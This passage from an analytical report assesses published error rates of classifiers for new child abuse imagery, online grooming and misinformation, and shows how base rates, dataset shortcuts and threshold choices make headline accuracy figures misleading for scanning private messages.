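Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, sells a tool called Safer that combines hash matching with a classifier for new CSAM. Thorn trains the classifier partly on reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so it has access to real material that most researchers lack. Thorn's *Safer impact report 2026* (2026) counts more than 3.84 million files that the classifier flagged as potential new CSAM. The count shows how widely customers use the tool but not how many of the flagged files were CSAM.

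The press has reported that the tool has 99 per cent precision, as in the headline *New AI tool detects child sexual abuse material with ‘99% precision’*. Even if that figure is correct for Thorn's own test, precision could be very different on private messages, because it falls as CSAM becomes rarer. Suppose a classifier has 80 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.8 per cent. On a test set that is half CSAM, its precision is 99 per cent. If one picture in 10,000 is CSAM, its precision is about 1 per cent.

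Thorn works with Hive, a company that sells moderation software, on Safer. Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, said extensive testing had substantially reduced false positives and false negatives, but he would not share the statistics with Ars Technica (*Child safety org launches AI model trained on real child sex abuse images*, 2024). He argued that platforms would have no interest in a tool that was wrong 99 times out of 100. His argument is reasonable for public platforms that have chosen to buy the tool, but it can't replace a published error rate when a law might make scanning compulsory.

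Google has been more open about ShieldGemma 2, which detects sexual content in general rather than CSAM. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.64 on the sexual images from UnsafeBench, which Google's researchers had relabelled to fit their own policy. Four rival models scored between 0.38 and 0.57. Panchal and colleagues later measured 0.77 for ShieldGemma 2, which is, unusually, a higher score than the developer's own.

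However, the apparent improvement is not real. Panchal and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 2 had a precision of 65 per cent, but 65 per cent of their test images were sexual, so flagging images at random would have been just as precise. Their other figures for ShieldGemma 2 are slightly inconsistent, so this result deserves little weight. NudeNet, as is more usual, scored lower in their test than in its developers' own. Its developers reported 94.7 per cent accuracy on 2,000 of their own images, while Panchal and colleagues measured 68 per cent, though on harder images and possibly with a different version.

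### The results from North Rhine-Westphalia

One of the few public figures for classifiers on real abuse cases comes from ZAC NRW, the central cybercrime unit of the prosecution service in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The unit's internal research found false positive rates of 5 to 7 per cent, according to *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, an opinion piece by the researcher Vera Wilde in Internet Policy Review. The unit tested research classifiers, which are not in operational use, on material that investigators had seized from suspects. Such classifiers wrongly flag some pictures of babies in nappies and even flowers. They may flag flowers because they learned a pattern in the training pictures that has nothing to do with abuse, an error known as shortcut learning.

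These rates depend partly on the threshold the researchers chose. Wilde (2026) explains in *One Law, Two Problems* that they tuned the classifiers to miss as little as possible, because overlooking evidence is the worse mistake when investigators search a suspect's hard drive. With a higher threshold, the same classifiers would flag fewer harmless pictures, such as flowers, but miss more abuse. Wilde doesn't report recall, so readers can't judge whether the extra false positives were worthwhile. The rates also don't apply directly to private messages. A suspect's hard drive may hold more pornography and borderline pictures than an ordinary family's chats, and a messaging service would probably choose a higher threshold than an investigator.

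Even so, 5 to 7 per cent is in the middle of Scheffler and Mayer's range of 1 to 10 per cent, and it comes from specialists with lawful access to the right material. Scheffler and Mayer's warning therefore looks realistic for a classifier with a low threshold, but the result does not show what the best commercial classifiers can do.

Wilde goes further and argues that nobody can establish the accuracy of a classifier for unknown CSAM, even in principle. Analysts have confirmed each image on the list of known material, but there are no confirmed labels for material that nobody has seen. This is a strong argument about recall, because testing a classifier on confirmed images held back from training only measures its performance on the kinds of material that somebody has already found. Offenders may also change what they produce to avoid detection.

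The argument is weaker for false positives, because measuring their rate requires no unknown CSAM, only a large and representative sample of benign private pictures. Volunteers could donate such a sample, or a classifier could run on their phones and report only the number of pictures it flagged. Donors might well leave out their most intimate pictures, which are the most likely to be flagged, so the measured rate would be a lower limit.

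## How accurately can software detect child grooming?

On the chats that most researchers use for testing, good classifiers find about 95 per cent of grooming conversations and wrongly flag fewer than one benign conversation in 200. These error rates are far lower than those for nudity. But they are a poor guide to how classifiers perform on private messages, because the "children" in these chats are adult decoys and the benign chats come from different websites. Results were much weaker in a test that used young people's real messages and covered grooming among other risks.

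### Four tasks under one name

Papers on grooming detection deal with at least four tasks:

- **Finding a grooming conversation.** The program reads a whole chat and decides whether one person is grooming the other.
- **Finding the offender.** The program reads everything each user has written, often in several chats, and picks out the offenders.
- **Flagging single messages.** The program picks out the lines that show grooming.
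- **Raising an alarm in time.** The program reads a chat as it unfolds and has to flag it before the child comes to harm.

A program can be good at finding offenders but useless at flagging the lines most typical of grooming. PAN's 2012 competition asked entrants to do both. The team that won at finding offenders had an F0.5 score of 0.935, but scored 0.0002 at flagging lines. The best score for flagging lines was only 0.476, from a team that came seventh at finding offenders.

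The two scores also reward different things. F0.5 gives more weight to precision, which suits a task where a false positive means accusing an innocent person. For lines, the organisers used F3, which gives far more weight to recall:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall).

A program that finds 90 per cent of the relevant lines has an F3 score of about 0.47 even if 91 per cent of the lines it flags are irrelevant. So even the best entry may have produced mostly false positives. Part of the problem was that nobody had defined the task well. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, which describes one of the entries, notes that there were no guidelines on which posts counted as grooming.

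Two of the three researchers behind the 97 per cent accuracy figure, Bogdanova and Rosso, also entered the competition. They came 13th of 16 at finding offenders, with an F0.5 score of 0.03. Their entry may have used a different method or gone wrong, but the result is a reason not to assume that a figure from one test will hold in another. Telling 20 offenders' files from 20 cybersex files is much easier than finding a few hundred offenders among more than 200,000 users.

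### The PAN-2012 chats

Most later studies use the chats from this competition, known as PAN-2012. Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, counted 222,055 conversations in the collection. Of these, 5,753 (2.6 per cent) included an offender. Only 394 of the 307,693 users (about 0.13 per cent) were offenders, far below the 4 per cent maximum that Bogdanova and colleagues gave.

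The grooming chats come from Perverted Justice, so they are between real offenders and adults posing as children. The benign chats come from sources including IRC (an old system of chat rooms) and Omegle (a website that paired strangers for conversation). Many of the Omegle chats are sexual. The organisers included them so that programs would have to distinguish grooming from sexual talk between adults as well as from small talk.

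The organisers labelled the chats by where they came from, without reading each one. Hamm and McKeever point out that some Omegle chats labelled benign may contain grooming. If a program correctly flagged such a chat, the result would count as a false positive.

Researchers use decoy chats because they can rarely get real ones. Conversations between offenders and children are evidence of a crime, and publishing them could harm the victims again. Hamm and McKeever mention two exceptions. Ngo and colleagues obtained offenders' chats from the dark web with the help of a national reporting centre, and Cheong and colleagues used chats from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children. Neither collection is public, so other researchers cannot check or build on the results.

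### Learning the source instead of the grooming

In PAN-2012, every grooming chat comes from one website, Perverted Justice, and every benign chat comes from somewhere else. A program can therefore score well by recognising chats from that site rather than grooming itself. Those chats might differ from the others in their slang, their length, the American towns they mention, or the way decoys draw out an offender's intentions. An image classifier that flags flowers may be using the same kind of shortcut.

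A program trained on both sides of chats with decoys learns how adults write when they imitate children, and real children may write differently. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) cites research showing that chats with real victims, police officers and decoys differ in their language, and warns that models trained on sting operations may therefore generalise badly.

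*A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) tested language models on chats with all three groups and compared the models' ratings with human judgements of each chat's risk. The models failed to flag passages in which the offender used hints or coded language. This is a serious weakness because offenders have good reason to write that way to avoid detection.

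The chats are also old. Perverted Justice stopped its work in 2019, and everything in PAN-2012 dates from 2012 or earlier. Teenagers now reply to videos, send disappearing pictures and rarely use punctuation marks to type a kiss emoticon.

### Results on whole conversations

In *Enhanced Online Grooming Detection Employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis*, Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem of sources by testing only whether an adult is talking to a child. Their program uses a model to score each message from 0 (written by a child) to 1 (written by an adult), and ignores messages with a score near 0.5, which people of any age might send. It then runs a statistical test on each person's remaining messages, and flags the conversation if one person is significantly adult and the other significantly childlike.

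The researchers trained several models on Perverted Justice transcripts and tested them on PAN-2012. At one of the best settings, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, correctly flagged 1,107 of 1,172 grooming conversations and wrongly flagged 27 of 10,336 benign ones. A stricter setting cut false positives to 5 but raised missed grooming conversations from 65 to 227.

The model was much worse at judging single messages. It correctly classified 83 to 89 per cent of messages in Perverted Justice transcripts that it had not seen in training, and 65 to 67 per cent of messages in PAN-2012, even after excluding its least confident predictions. Whole conversations are easier to judge because a program can combine many weak predictions. If it classifies two thirds of messages correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 50 messages is right about 99 per cent of the time. But a service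 that has to judge a new contact's first few messages gets little of this benefit.

The recall of 94 per cent that Street and colleagues report is likely too high, because many of the test's grooming chats were probably in the training data. They present the result as evidence that the method works on a different dataset, but they also report that PAN-2012 contains 80 per cent of an earlier version of the Perverted Justice collection. The overlap does not affect the false positive rate, since none of the benign chats were in the training data.

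Hamm and McKeever compared older machine learning methods with a newer language model. They trained two support vector machines, one that separates the groups with a straight boundary and one that can use a curved one. They also fine-tuned (further trained) LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small language model that Meta released in September 2024. They trained all three models on 70 per cent of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

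The false positive rates in this table follow from the counts or from the reported precision and recall.

| Study | Classifier | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street and colleagues | Support vector machine | 96% | 61% | 0.3% |
| Street and colleagues | RoBERTa, lenient setting | 98% | 94% | 0.3% |
| Street and colleagues | RoBERTa, strict setting | 99% | 81% | 0.05% |
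| Hamm and McKeever | Support vector machine, straight boundary | 90% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Hamm and McKeever | Support vector machine, curved boundary | 98% | 94% | 0.1% |
| Hamm and McKeever | LLaMA 3.2 1B | 99% (probably an average) | 99% (probably an average) | – |

The precision figures from the two studies are not comparable, because high precision is easier to achieve when harmful items are more common. About 10 per cent of the conversations in Street and colleagues' test involved grooming, compared with 3.6 per cent in Hamm and McKeever's data.

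These programs all have false positive rates below 1 per cent, which is better than the one in 10 to one in 100 that Scheffler and Mayer warn of. But each rate is for whole conversations, not individual messages, so a false positive could expose weeks of private talk.

### Do large language models do better?

Hamm and McKeever conclude that LLaMA outperforms the older methods, based on its precision and recall of 0.99, but those scores are inconsistent with its reported accuracy of 0.99. Only 3.6 per cent of the conversations contained an offender, so a model that found 99 per cent of those with 99 per cent precision would make fewer than one mistake per 1,000 conversations, and its accuracy would round to 1.00. An accuracy of 0.99 means at least five mistakes per 1,000.

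The most likely explanation is that the 0.99 figures are averages over grooming and benign conversations. Benign conversations are so numerous that a program can miss many offenders without lowering such an average much. The figures for the support vector machines seem to be for grooming conversations alone, and both machines had an accuracy of 1.00, so the language model probably made more mistakes than either of them.

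The same problem affects their test on finding offenders, where LLaMA was again 99 per cent accurate. In the original PAN-2012 test set, 254 of 218,702 users were offenders, so a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99.9 per cent of users. If the researchers counted each user once, LLaMA did worse than such a program.

Another reason to doubt the scores for conversations is that the same offenders may appear in both the training and test data. The 5,753 grooming conversations come from 394 offenders, an average of about 15 each, and Hamm and McKeever do not mention keeping each offender's chats together when they split the data. If they did not, the classifiers could have learned to recognise particular people, and their scores would be too high for offenders they had never seen.

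Other results on PAN-2012 are also close to perfect. Hamm and McKeever cite Nguyen and colleagues, who fine-tuned an older and larger model, LLaMA 2 7B, and reported an F1 score of 0.98. Fauzi and colleagues got the same score with a support vector machine. Much larger models are on sale in 2026 and would probably be better at following hints and context, but scores on PAN-2012 are already so high that the test could hardly measure the improvement. These models may also have been trained on the Perverted Justice chats, since the transcripts were on a public website for years.

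According to Hamm and McKeever, Cook and colleagues found that machine learning was worse than people at a harder task, recognising 11 known strategies that groomers use in these same chats. They argued that people need to check and interpret the program's output. A moderator deciding whether to report someone needs to know what the person did, and a score of 0.97 for the whole chat does not help much with that.

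### Raising the alarm in time

These programs read chats that had already ended, which may help the police sort through a suspect's messages but does not protect the child. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) therefore defined a separate task, in which the program reads an ongoing chat from the beginning and must recognise grooming as early and as accurately as it can.

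Street and colleagues cite an analysis of confidential transcripts in which the most serious harm, such as the child sending sexual pictures, came 50 to 70 per cent of the way through the conversation. A program that needs the whole conversation would be too late for these children. At some settings, their own method ignores about 30 per cent of messages, so it needs a longer chat before it can classify the conversation.

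Early messages also contain less evidence. Hamm and McKeever describe O'Connell's widely used account of grooming, in which the offender typically starts with friendly chat and then asks about the child's interests. The offender next asks whether adults are watching, then tries to build trust and exclusivity, and only after that brings up sex and plans to meet. The opening stages look like any new friendship. To detect grooming at that point, a service would have to set a low threshold and accept more false positives.

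Checking a chat repeatedly produces more false positives, since each check is another chance to flag a benign conversation. If a program had a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent per check and the checks were independent, it would flag about 14 per cent of benign conversations over 50 checks. In practice each check covers mostly the same messages as the one before, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 0.3 per cent. A false positive rate for finished chats therefore underestimates the rate for live monitoring.

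In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) developed a method that picks the best point in a chat for early intervention.

Better training data would help as well. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a way to train on sensitive chats without gathering them in one place. In federated learning, each device trains the model on its own messages and sends back only the changes to the model. Differential privacy adds random noise to prevent anyone from working out a person's messages from those changes. This could let researchers train models on realistic conversations, although somebody would still have to label the messages as grooming or benign.

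### Real messages from young people

The best alternative to decoy chats is to ask young people for their own messages. One research project collected 15,547 private Instagram conversations from 150 young people, who flagged 326 of the conversations (2.1 per cent) as sexually risky.

Ali, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Meta*, used a larger collection of 28,725 Instagram conversations from 172 people in the United States, aged 13 to 21. The participants marked the conversations that had made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe. These could involve sexual messages, harassment, threats, drug sales or self-injury, so the test covered more than grooming.

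The researchers trained classifiers on equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. A classifier that used text, images and metadata had an AUC of 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used only metadata, such as the length of the conversation and the number of people in it, scored 0.81. A service could therefore detect unsafe conversations almost as well without reading any messages, though the classifier needed the content to tell one kind of risk from another.

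An AUC of 0.83 is modest, as a rough calculation shows. If the scores of safe and unsafe conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with this AUC wrongly flags about 9 per cent of safe conversations when it finds half of the unsafe ones, and about 31 per cent when it finds 80 per cent of the unsafe ones. The corresponding false positive rates on PAN-2012 were below 0.5 per cent.

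The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Instagram classifiers, which had to recognise many kinds of harm at once and used simpler methods than RoBERTa or LLaMA. But much of the gap probably comes from the data. In the Instagram study, the same young people sent and received both the safe and the unsafe messages on the same service, so a program could not tell them apart by recognising the website.

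The participants' own labels are valuable because outsiders often disagree with young people about what was harmful. Ali and colleagues cite earlier research that found low agreement between researchers' and participants' labels. But a conversation can be uncomfortable and unsafe without being grooming, such as when a classmate keeps asking for a nude picture. A successful groomer may also make a child feel safe and special, so the child might not flag the conversation at all.

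The participants are also not a random sample, because only people with at least two conversations that had made them feel unsafe could take part. An average teenager may have fewer such conversations.

### Benign conversations that resemble grooming

The most obvious risk is false alarms about conversations between children and adults they know. Street and colleagues' test is whether an adult is talking to a child, so it would flag a father who asks where his daughter is and offers to pick her up, or a coach who arranges a lift to a match. They acknowledge this and suggest adding a second program that looks for sexual language. That should spare most families and coaches, but it would also miss grooming that has not yet turned sexual, when an alarm would be most useful.

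Their false positive rate of 0.3 per cent does not measure how often such families would be wrongly flagged. Nobody knows the ages of the people in PAN-2012's benign chats, and strangers on Omegle or in chat rooms are unlikely to be talking to their own children. The rate could be much higher on a family messaging service.

Affection may also cause errors, because a classifier that learned to treat warmth and compliments as warning signs could flag messages from an affectionate aunt. Hamm and McKeever used a language model to judge the tone of the chats and found that offenders were positive in 47 per cent of grooming conversations, compared with 26 per cent for benign conversations. The comparison is uneven, because it covers only the offender's side of the grooming chats but both sides of the benign ones. Hamm and McKeever also conclude that a positive tone makes grooming easier to detect,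 but both of their support vector machines detected a slightly smaller share of the positive-toned grooming than of the negative-toned.

Teenage couples' messages can be hard to tell from grooming because both may include sexual talk, secrecy from parents and plans to meet. The main differences are the ages of the people involved and whether one is manipulating the other. Profiles are unreliable evidence of age, since both offenders and children lie about it, and writing style is not much better for people close in age. Peersman and colleagues' classifier told under-16s from over-16s with only 71.3 per cent accuracy. It would often fail to distinguish a 15-year-old boyfriend from a 20-year-old man, and an offender can make the task harder by writing like a child.

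The Instagram studies come closest to testing this because they include real conversations between teenagers. PAN-2012 has sexual chats between strangers, whom its organisers took to be adults, but no group of benign chats known to be between relatives or teenage partners.

### Languages other than English

Almost all of this evidence is for English. The Perverted Justice chats are American, and Ali and colleagues accepted only English speakers. Hamm and McKeever used an automatic language detector to remove conversations in other languages from PAN-2012, which cut the collection from 222,055 to 160,773. All 61,282 discarded conversations were benign.

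Many of the discarded chats may have been in English, because language detectors often fail on short messages full of slang. The researchers removed more than a quarter of the benign material before the test, but a messaging service would have to classify short, misspelt and multilingual chats too. The published false positive rates do not cover such chats.

### The 88 per cent figure for Microsoft's tool

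The European Commission attributed an accuracy of 88 per cent to Microsoft's grooming detection tool in its 2022 impact assessment for the proposed Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, a law that could require services to scan messages. This is the grooming detection figure that matters most in European politics, and it did not come from any of the tests described above.

How often a tool with 88 per cent accuracy would flag innocent users depends on how "accuracy" is defined and which conversations were used to calculate it. In the strict sense, accuracy is the share of all conversations classified correctly. By that definition, a tool that is 88 per cent accurate on a test set that is half grooming could have any false positive rate from zero to 24 per cent. If only 2 per cent of the conversations were harmful, as in the Instagram collection from 150 young people, the same accuracy would mean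 that the tool wrongly flagged at least 10 per cent of the benign ones.

If the figure is instead a precision, 12 of every 100 flagged conversations would be benign. That would be a good result if it came from everyday use on a large service, but it would not measure how much grooming the tool misses. Like the 99 per cent precision reported for Thorn's tool, it also would not apply to a service where harmful content is rarer.

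## How accurately can software detect misinformation?

Misinformation classifiers have some of the best and worst published scores in this field. On one popular collection of news articles, they wrongly flag fewer than one in 100 genuine articles. The same classifiers wrongly flag more than half of the true statements in a collection of short political claims. Scheffler and Mayer's range of 70 to 97 per cent gives little idea of this variation because it draws on only one misinformation study, of Twitter posts during crises.

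### What each method needs

"Misinformation detection" covers several methods. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025) lists three kinds of clue classifiers typically use: an item's content, how it spreads, and the credibility of the people sharing it. Other programs search for evidence about a claim or for a published fact-check of it.

| Method | What the software needs | What a private message lacks |
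|---|---|---|
| Judging the writing style | The text, preferably a whole article | Length, since many messages are only a few words long |
| Judging the source or the pattern of sharing | The publisher, the sender's record, and who passed the item on | Often a named source, and a public trail of shares |
| Checking a claim against evidence | A claim and documents that bear on it | Public evidence, if the claim is about private life |
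| Matching a claim to earlier fact-checks | A claim and a list of published fact-checks | A matching fact-check, in most cases |

End-to-end encryption adds to these problems because the provider may know who messages whom, but cannot see which messages carry the same rumour. If a program on the phone sends a claim to a search engine to look for evidence, it reveals part of the message. Kamara and colleagues consider metadata analysis one of the methods most compatible with encryption, but social media services have used it mainly to find groups of accounts running a coordinated campaign, which is a different task from finding a false message.

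Most private messages, such as "See you at seven", make no claim that anyone could check. A program would first have to pick out the ones that do. The tests below skip that step because they contain only news articles, posts and claims, so they can't show how often a classifier would flag messages with nothing to check.

### Near-perfect scores on ISOT

Many studies use a collection of articles called ISOT and report accuracy above 99 per cent. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) investigated why the scores are so high. ISOT contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma trained a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or pair of words. It was 99.1 per cent accurate on articles held back from training, and mislabelled 24 of the 4,186 real ones as fake.

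The classifier had learned to recognise Reuters articles. It treated "said" and the names of weekdays as signs of real news, and "video" and "featured image" as signs of fake news. Because of duplicates, almost a fifth of the test articles were also in the training data. Verma removed the duplicates and the name "Reuters", but the scores barely fell. Without the 1,000 most predictive words, the F1 score was still 0.93. Another classifier, given only each article's subject label, classified every article correctly because the real and fake articles had different sets of labels.

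Verma then made the test data less and less like the training data and compared the simple classifier with DistilBERT, a small language model. The false positive rates in this table follow from the published counts, recall and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of real items classified correctly).

| Test | Simple classifier: recall | Simple classifier: false positive rate | DistilBERT: recall | DistilBERT: false positive rate |
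|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ISOT articles | 99% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| Later ISOT articles | 99% | 0.4% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| ISOT articles on other topics | 95% | 5.5% | 99.9% | 77% |
| Short political claims (LIAR) | 70% | 62% | 64% | 54% |

The change of period did not worsen the results, probably because the publishers' house styles hardly changed between 2016 and 2017. The change of topic made them much worse. DistilBERT, whose training data included real Reuters articles about US politics, wrongly flagged 77 per cent of real Reuters articles about world news. A better threshold would have prevented many of these errors, but a developer needs labelled articles on the new topic to find it. The usual test, on held-back articles about the old topics, did not reveal the problem, as DistilBERT's F1 score was 0.9995.

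LIAR is a collection of short political statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has rated on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Verma counted the three lowest ratings as false and tested on 1,267 statements averaging 18 words. Both classifiers were less accurate than labelling every statement true, which would be right 56 per cent of the time. The statements differ from the ISOT articles in both length and source, so the test can't show which difference mattered more. Private messages would also differ from the ISOT articles in both ways.

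### Results on other datasets

Classifiers can also be much less accurate on collections they weren't trained on. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) tested a language model on two collections of Urdu news. When the model was trained and tested on the same collection, its F1 score was 0.93 on the first and 0.95 on the second. When it was trained on the second and tested on the first, its score fell to 0.77. When it was trained on the first and tested on the second, its score was 0.005, because it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles as fake. Half of the articles tested were real, so its false positive rate was above 99 per cent.

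*How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors* (2023) trained several classifiers on one English-language dataset at a time and tested them on the others. The language models' F1 scores usually dropped substantially. Scores fell less for two older methods that combine many weak classifiers, and when trained on LIAR, these methods scored higher on one outside dataset than on LIAR itself. The newest or largest model is not always the safest choice for unfamiliar material.

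Classifiers tested on new material can miss misinformation as well as produce false positives. *Yesterday's News* (2024) found that classifiers missed many unreliable articles, while their F1 scores for reliable ones were mostly between 0.85 and 0.95. They did worse on publishers and topics they had not seen in training, and those trained without articles from one political side did poorly on articles from that side.

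*E-CaTCH* (2025) is the main counterexample. This classifier uses the text and pictures in social media posts, and the timing of posts about the same event. It was 88 to 90 per cent accurate when trained on one dataset and tested on another. But it needs a stream of posts about each event, which a service checking one private message at a time does not have.

### Language models as fact-checkers

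A large language model can check a claim against what it learned in training, and it can also search for evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes the standard design for checking claims against evidence. A retriever selects the documents most relevant to a claim, and a verifier decides whether they support it, refute it or do neither.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate about 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Without web search or other help, the standard models had average F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored just 0.06 higher on average. This measure is harsh because confusing "true" with "mostly true" counts as much as confusing it with "false". In an earlier study they cite,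 GPT-3 was nearly 70 per cent accurate when it only had to choose between true and false.

Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of two Gemini models, which hardly ever linked to a source. Part of GPT-4o's gain probably came from looking up the answer, since 46 per cent of its responses linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, which raised the best score to 0.90. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to pick the right summary and copy the verdict. For 96 per cent of the claims, the right summary was among the top three search results. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can match claims to earlier fact-checks, but little evidence that they can judge new claims.

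Private messages would be harder to match. The search used PolitiFact's wording of each claim and the name of the person who made it, whereas a forwarded rumour may be reworded and anonymous. Every claim in the test also had a matching fact-check, so the test could not show how often the program would link an innocent message, such as someone asking a friend whether a rumour is true, to the wrong fact-check.

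When a claim has no earlier fact-check, the program has to find evidence, which is also hard. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested a small open model on claims from several datasets. With a small set of relevant documents, the model was 65 per cent accurate on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web. When it had to search full document collections, its accuracy across the datasets fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. In 33 of the 34 cases where the system wrongly reported too little evidence, it already had all the evidence it needed. Such errors matter less to an innocent sender if the service flags only claims the program judges to be false.

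Chatbots with web access look much more accurate in some tests. In *Althea* (2026), ChatGPT with GPT-5 judged all ten test claims correctly, while Google's AI Mode missed one and Perplexity missed two. Ten claims are too few to establish an error rate, because a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 tries. Only two of the claims were true, so the test provides almost no evidence about false positives.

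NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, measures the opposite error, which is how often chatbots repeat false claims. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that developers had meanwhile given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions, which improved some answers but spread falsehoods in others. The rate was still above 28 per cent in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a later test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots did "surprisingly well".

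### Who decides what is false

All these scores depend on taking somebody's verdict as the truth, and people often disagree. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, compared two chatbots that answer questions on X (formerly Twitter) with human fact-checkers. In a version based on 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 per cent of the time. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) cite later figures from the same project, based on 188 posts, in which the Grok-3 model agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. A low score on posts like these may be due as much to the difficulty of the question as to the quality of the software.

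Agreement is much higher on claims that professional organisations choose to check. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), Lee, Xiong and colleagues found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and the fact-checking site Snopes had rated. The ratings differed for 228, but only one real conflict remained after the researchers allowed for minor differences between the rating scales. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at posts on X with several verdicts. When the verdicts came from professional fact-checks that users had linked to, an average of 97.9 per cent agreed with the majority, compared with 83.1 per cent when they came from Community Notes, which volunteers write.

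Professional fact-checkers probably agree so often partly because they pick claims they can settle. The 749 matching claims were only 6.4 per cent of those Lee and colleagues compared. A service that scanned every message would encounter many claims that no fact-checker would pick.

Some apparent false positives are mistakes in the labels. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts' agreement on whether claims were true was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had labelled false and the experts had marked as true. In 60 per cent of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, the experts had marked as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

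### Satire, opinion and breaking news

Satire is a common source of false positives because it imitates the material it mocks. According to *FakeSpotter* (2026), satire and misinformation share emotional language, villains and claims that nobody can disprove. A classifier given only the text cannot determine what the writer intended. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, trained ten small models to distinguish satire from fake news in 20,000 Reddit posts, and the most accurate classified 87.6 per cent correctly. In a private chat, the recipient usually knows that the sender is joking, but a classifier lacks that context.

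Opinions pose a different problem because many are neither true nor false. *Transforming Fake News* (2021) tested whether classifiers do better on other datasets when opinion pieces are removed from their training data. Classifiers trained on one dataset improved, but those trained on another, ISOT, generally did not.

True reports can look false when they are new. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,392 claims drawn from 737 news events of November 2025. The models had to label each claim as real, fake or ambiguous, using evidence available up to a certain date. GPT-5.2 was 48 per cent accurate with evidence from at least three days before the event, 76 per cent with evidence up to the day itself, and 77 per cent with three more days of coverage. The best model reached 82 per cent. The evidence included only headlines, sources and dates, not full articles, which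 may have lowered the scores.

Xu and colleagues tested whether programs decline to judge until they have enough evidence, counting "ambiguous" as the right answer whenever the evidence was too thin. With only the earliest evidence, GPT-5.2 was right 81 per cent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was right only 24 per cent of the time because it kept giving definite verdicts. But a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84 per cent, slightly better than GPT-5.2.

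The United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. When the magazine Wired tested chatbots on the news, some denied it, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", while Claude and Google got it right. A messaging service that relied on such an answer would have flagged a true report as misinformation just as people were rushing to share it.

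### WhatsApp tiplines

The main alternative on encrypted services is to let users choose which messages to have checked. Anyone can forward a suspicious message to an account called a tipline, which replies with a fact-check if there is one. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes several versions. WhatsApp hosts tiplines run by independent fact-checking organisations, while LINE, an encrypted app popular in Taiwan and Japan, has a single official account. During Brazil's 2022 election, fact-checkers and the election authority ran a WhatsApp bot that also answered questions.

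Software still helps by matching each submission to earlier fact-checks, since content is often repeated. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) found in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* that people in public WhatsApp groups in Brazil and India kept sharing a large amount of misinformation after fact-checkers had debunked it.

Tiplines also bring new rumours to fact-checkers' attention. In *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021) studied a tipline from India's 2019 national election. They compared its submissions with messages in large public WhatsApp groups and found that it covered the most popular content well. Most of that content tended to reach the tipline before it appeared in the groups. Nobody can make the same comparison for private chats, so the tipline's coverage of those is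 unknown. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) extended this research to state elections and to claims in several languages.

Letting users forward messages for fact-checking intrudes on privacy much less than scanning does, because outsiders see only what a user chooses to forward. The original sender has not agreed to this, but any recipient can already show a message to others. If the software picks the wrong fact-check, the user gets a misleading answer, but nobody flags or reports the sender.

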